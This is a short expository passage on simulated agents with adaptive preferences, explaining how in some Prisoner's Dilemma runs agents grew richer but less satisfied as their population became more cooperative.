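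Choosing preferences to increase satisfaction did not reliably make the agents more satisfied, either. In some runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, agents grew richer but less satisfied as the population became more cooperative. Their preferences had adapted to a population where betrayal was common and had not yet adjusted to the change.
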